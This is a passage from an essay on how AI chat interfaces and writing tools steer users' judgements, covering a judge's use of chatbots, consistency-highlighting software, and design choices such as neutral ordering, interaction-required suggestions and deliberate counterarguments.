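The trampoline example is weaker than it first appears. Newsom had already consulted two models in chat windows and noticed a difference between them. Asking GPT-4 ten times would only have strengthened his impression, since all ten answers tended to support it. The disagreement came from using a newer Google model, and Nielsen and colleagues found it with their first single answer from each model. Newsom could therefore have found it by asking one more question in a chat window, if Gemini already answered that way in 2024. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't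 know whether Bard's original answer was typical.

In *Deleon*, Newsom did by hand roughly what Nielsen and colleagues recommend. When they repeated his exercise with software that coloured matching sentences, they found the same common core in the answers, and it persisted when they collected many more. The software would have saved him work and left a better record, but it wouldn't have changed his conclusion. Nielsen and colleagues don't endorse his use of consistency as a sign of correctness, and they warn that consistent answers can make people doubt correct beliefs.

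The colouring could even have made him too comfortable. It marks sentences with similar wording, which doesn't settle whether a cashier who stands still at gunpoint has been "physically restrained". Some of the answers Nielsen and colleagues print include locking a person in a room, which needs no bodily contact and so fits Newsom's core less well. A reader who sees a matching colour in every answer may not stop to consider that difference.

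There is also no direct evidence that the chat window changed what Newsom thought. Nielsen and colleagues infer that he used one, and no judge has tried the alternative in an experiment. The models' answers didn't decide either case. The argument doesn't show that a different window would have led to a different opinion, but it does show what a chat window makes easy to miss, and that is still a good reason for courts to keep records and consult more than one model.

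### Should designers try to be neutral?

The tool that Nielsen and colleagues recommend also steers people. It can show the same answers in Gero and colleagues' coloured grid, where a judge might see agreement, or in their interleaved view, where she might see disagreement. Nielsen and colleagues suggest offering both views, but one still has to appear first. The eye-tracking study found that GP-TSM's grey text also steers readers.

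Some designers conclude that they should minimise steering. The best argument is that people rarely notice the influence and warnings haven't stopped it, so the surest protection is to design interfaces that steer less. Designers can't eliminate steering, but some presentations steer less than others. For example, single-word suggestions made writing more predictable, but phrase suggestions did so even more. Designers could offer shorter suggestions, avoid defaults on contested questions, or show several options. They could also put the points of a summary in a random order for each reader. The first point would still sway each reader, but the software would no longer push everyone in the same direction.

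Neutral content is harder to define than a neutral order. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes efforts to train chatbots to give neutral perspectives on partisan issues. This works best when people disagree about values. When the evidence strongly favours one side, giving both sides equal space would mislead people, so someone has to decide which kind of disagreement each question involves.

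Others would make the AI's influence visible and let people decide how much of it to accept. People want different amounts, so a fixed limit will suit some of them badly. A student writing in a second language may welcome the AI's phrasing but want the argument to be her own. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a design in which the writer builds the AI's revision by choosing from a few suggested words at each step. In its example, a writer introducing a book is offered "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". Seeing them together, she realizes that the suggestions exaggerate and that she needs to work out what makes the book engaging. A finished paragraph might have contained only one of these phrases, and she might have accepted it.

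People in the 2026 experiments shifted their opinions despite a general warning about the bias. Seeing three exaggerated phrases is much more specific than that warning, but whether specific evidence of a slant protects people's opinions is an open question. The example is imaginary, and the four students who used the similarity bars weren't tested for changes of opinion.

A more forceful approach is to challenge people on purpose. Once a one-sided draft has influenced someone, neutral presentation may not change her view. A strong counterargument gives her a reason to reconsider, and if it changes her mind, that is legitimate persuasion. Waldon and colleagues similarly recommend that judges ask a chatbot for the strongest arguments on both sides.

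Nielsen and colleagues fear that this would still anchor judges, especially in close cases. The chatbot has to present one side first, and it may argue one side better than the other. People may also give in to an unjustified challenge. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. The AI gave only its answer, so a challenge with fluent arguments might well sway people more.

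Designers who choose which opinions to challenge also take a side. They could avoid this by challenging every view a user expresses, but that would unsettle sound opinions as often as unsound ones. Letting users request a challenge is safer, although the people who most need one may be the least likely to ask.

Minimising steering is the best starting point, because users don't have to do anything and designers can measure whether it works. They can show two groups the same content in different orders and compare what the groups conclude. If a difference remains, showing it to users takes little effort and may help. Deliberately challenging the user makes most sense when they are about to make an important decision and have time to weigh the reply. A judge, for example, could write down her tentative view before asking the software for the case against it, which would at least leave a record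 of what she thought beforehand.
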